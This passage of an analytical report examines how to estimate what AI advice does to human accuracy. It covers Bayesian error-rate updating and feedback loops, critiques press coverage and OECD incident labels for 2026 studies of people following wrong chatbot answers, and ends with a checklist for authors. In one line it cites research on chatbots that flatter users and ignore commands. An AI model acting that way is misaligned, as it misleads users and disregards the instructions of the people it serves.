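New data can narrow the ranges. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes Bayesian methods, which combine an expert's initial belief with limited evidence. Suppose an analyst gives the 8% AI error rate the weight of 50 checked answers, 4 of them wrong. The analyst then checks 200 answers to real consumer questions and finds 24 errors. The new error rate estimate is (4 + 24) / (50 + 200), or 11.2%, and the central gain falls from 1.7 to 1.4 points. The same paper warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, high-profile failure. Someone who has just read about the film-trivia study might well start with too high an AI error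 rate.

A simulation covers uncertainty about the inputs but not about the formula. If the formula leaves out an important effect, such as the loss of skill, more random draws will not reveal it.

### Where feedback makes a single figure meaningless

The formula assumes that using the AI doesn't change the formula's inputs. That may be close enough to true for one class of questions over a year or so. Over longer periods, training on people's mistaken beliefs may raise the AI error rate, and a decline in public contributions may lower alternative accuracy.

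Suppose each point of accuracy that a population loses causes a further loss of k points in the next round. If k is below 1, the total is

total loss = first loss × (1 + k + k² + …) = first loss / (1 − k)

The unfavorable case starts with a loss of 3.3 points. The total loss is about 4 points if k is 0.2 and about 17 if k is 0.8. If k is 1 or more, the sum has no finite value, and losses continue until something outside the formula stops them. Nobody has measured k for AI advice, so the total is unknown. Multiplying the first-round inputs together gives a figure that looks precise but covers only the first round of losses.

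An average can also describe an outcome that never happens. In the simplified version of Ahana Biswas's model, the share of people who accept AI answers unchecked can settle at 7% or 93%. If the two are equally likely, the average is 50%, but the population would not stay at that level. Describing both outcomes, with the conditions for each, is more informative than giving the average.

Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as labor market disruption. A decline in shared knowledge seems to be such a risk. Even without feedback, a majority vote can become less accurate while individuals improve, so its accuracy can't be inferred from the change in average accuracy.

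### Press reports of the 2026 experiments

Constantin's June 2026 article follows the 80% figure with stories of people who ask chatbots whether to leave a job or what to do about a friend who upset them. The article notes that the results came from controlled conditions, but the 80% applies only to consultations about puzzles with a right answer. Whether to leave a job usually has no established right answer, so the share of wrong answers that people follow is undefined for it. The article also says confidence rose by 11.7%, but it rose by 11.7 percentage points, or about 18%.

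In a July article on the film-trivia study, Constantin explains that the researchers deliberately chose questions on which AI fails, then concludes that people who use AI products are learning never to say "I don't know". A single session can't show such learning. The headline figures also come from different sets of participants. "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% in Study 1b, confidence rose from 30 to 76 in Study 2, and the fall in accuracy from 27% to 9% pools several experiments.

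The headline's "three times less accurate" depends entirely on which AI the study used. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five of the six questions right. If participants had copied either of them as readily as they copied the study's model, they would have been about three times *more* accurate than people without AI.

Hale (2026) told TechRadar's readers, in *For humans, the capacity to say, 'I don't know,' is very important*, that AI "really might be harming our critical thinking skills". The film-trivia study by Marcoccia and colleagues can't show this, because it did not test people without the AI after they had used it. Because people relied on the AI less when they were paid for accuracy, Marcoccia and colleagues argue that AI changes people's willingness to use their judgment, not their capacity. Their evidence is also incomplete. Paid participants with AI were right only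 14% to 17% of the time, compared with 27% to 33% for paid participants without it, and we don't know whether larger payments would have closed the gap.

The Agence France-Presse story in the South China Morning Post cites the trials by Liu and colleagues and says that AI help diminished people's results "in the long run" when the tools were unavailable. The trials did find an after-effect, but they do not show that it lasts for months or that it would persist in people who went back to practicing alone.

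PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* is more informative because it reports that people rejected more wrong answers when they received payment and feedback. But it says these incentives made people double-check the chatbot, although people in that condition also did better without the chatbot.

### A laboratory study classed as an AI incident

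The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of harm from AI. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, such as injury or harm to people's health, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

The monitor lists the film-trivia study as an incident, and the OECD's *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* gives the reason as "direct harm to human cognitive health". But the researchers recorded only wrong answers to questions about films, which cost the participants at most a few tens of cents, and did not measure anyone's health. The errors were real, but no evidence links them to damaged health.

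Other entries treat similar research differently:

- The OECD's *Concerns Over Generative AI's Impact on Human Cognitive Skills* (2026) covers studies of memory and critical thinking, and calls them a hazard because the news coverage described no actual harm.
- The OECD's *Studies Link ChatGPT Use to Reduced Brain Activity and Cognitive Skills* (2026) also uses the hazard label, although students in those studies struggled to recall information.
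- The OECD's *Study Warns of Potential Memory Weakening from ChatGPT Use in Education* (2026) does the same for a Brazilian study in which students who used ChatGPT retained less in the long term. That is closer to lasting harm than anything in the film-trivia study.
- The OECD's *AI Chatbots Reinforce Harmful Behaviors and Ignore Commands* (2026) labels research on chatbot flattery an incident because it reported "actual observed effects".

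By that last standard, the brain-activity and memory studies would also be incidents, since researchers observed effects in those too. The labels seem to depend more on how a news story is worded than on what the researchers measured.

The method makes this likely because language models assign the labels after reading news summaries and articles, not the studies themselves. If the articles about an event receive different labels, the event gets the most common one. In the entry on the Brazilian study, the models labeled three articles as a hazard and one as background information. Such a vote does little to protect against errors in a press statement that several outlets repeat.

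The OECD acknowledges that it does not independently verify the information, that the entries are not its official views, and that the monitor is a starting point. It should also accept some false alarms in a monitor that looks for early signs of trouble, but the hazard label already exists for such signs and would have fitted this study better.

The labels matter because people may count them. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A mistaken label does little damage to a study of media attention, but it would do much more if someone used the number of incidents to estimate how many people AI has harmed.

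For each claim, the table names the missing steps of the extrapolation and gives a sentence that the evidence does support.

| Claim | Missing steps | Supported sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Constantin, June: people accept wrong AI answers 80% of the time | Reading the number; adjusting for other tasks | People who chose to consult a chatbot about a puzzle followed about 80% of its wrong answers, yet access to it raised average accuracy by about 5 points, although it was wrong half the time. |
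| Constantin, July: AI advice made people three times less accurate | Using a real AI error rate | With a chatbot that was almost always wrong about film details, people answered 9% of questions correctly, compared with 27% without it. |
| Hale: AI might be harming critical thinking skills | Allowing for change over time | People seldom admitted that they didn't know an answer while they had access to AI advice, even when the advice was wrong. |
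| South China Morning Post: AI diminishes results in the long run | Allowing for change over time | After using AI for exercises, people did worse and were less willing to keep trying once it was unavailable. |
| OECD: the film-trivia study is a case of actual harm to health | Every step after reading the number | People in an experiment often accepted wrong AI answers, which could plausibly lead to harm where the answers matter. |

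### A checklist for authors and reviewers

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance threshold for new causal claims, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, the harm from wrong advice passes this test easily. The 5-point gain from access does not, since the paper's standard errors imply a p-value of about 0.008 at best. A claim about a population should meet these further conditions:

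1. It names the people, the class of questions, the AI system and the period.
2. It gives accuracy with AI, accuracy without AI and the AI error rate together, and says whether a follow rate covers all questions or only consultations.
3. The AI error rate and alternative accuracy come from the same questions, and the alternative is what people would really use.
4. It counts "I don't know" separately from wrong answers.
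5. Every input has a range, with a note on whether it is measured or assumed, and the analysis varies inputs together as well as singly.
6. It reports the probability of a loss or a gain alongside the central figure.
7. Any claim about lost skill rests on a later test without AI and a comparison group.
8. Any claim about votes, public opinion or shared knowledge uses evidence on shared errors and feedback, and does not simply multiply an individual effect by the number of people.
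9. The headline and abstract make no broader claim than the results do.
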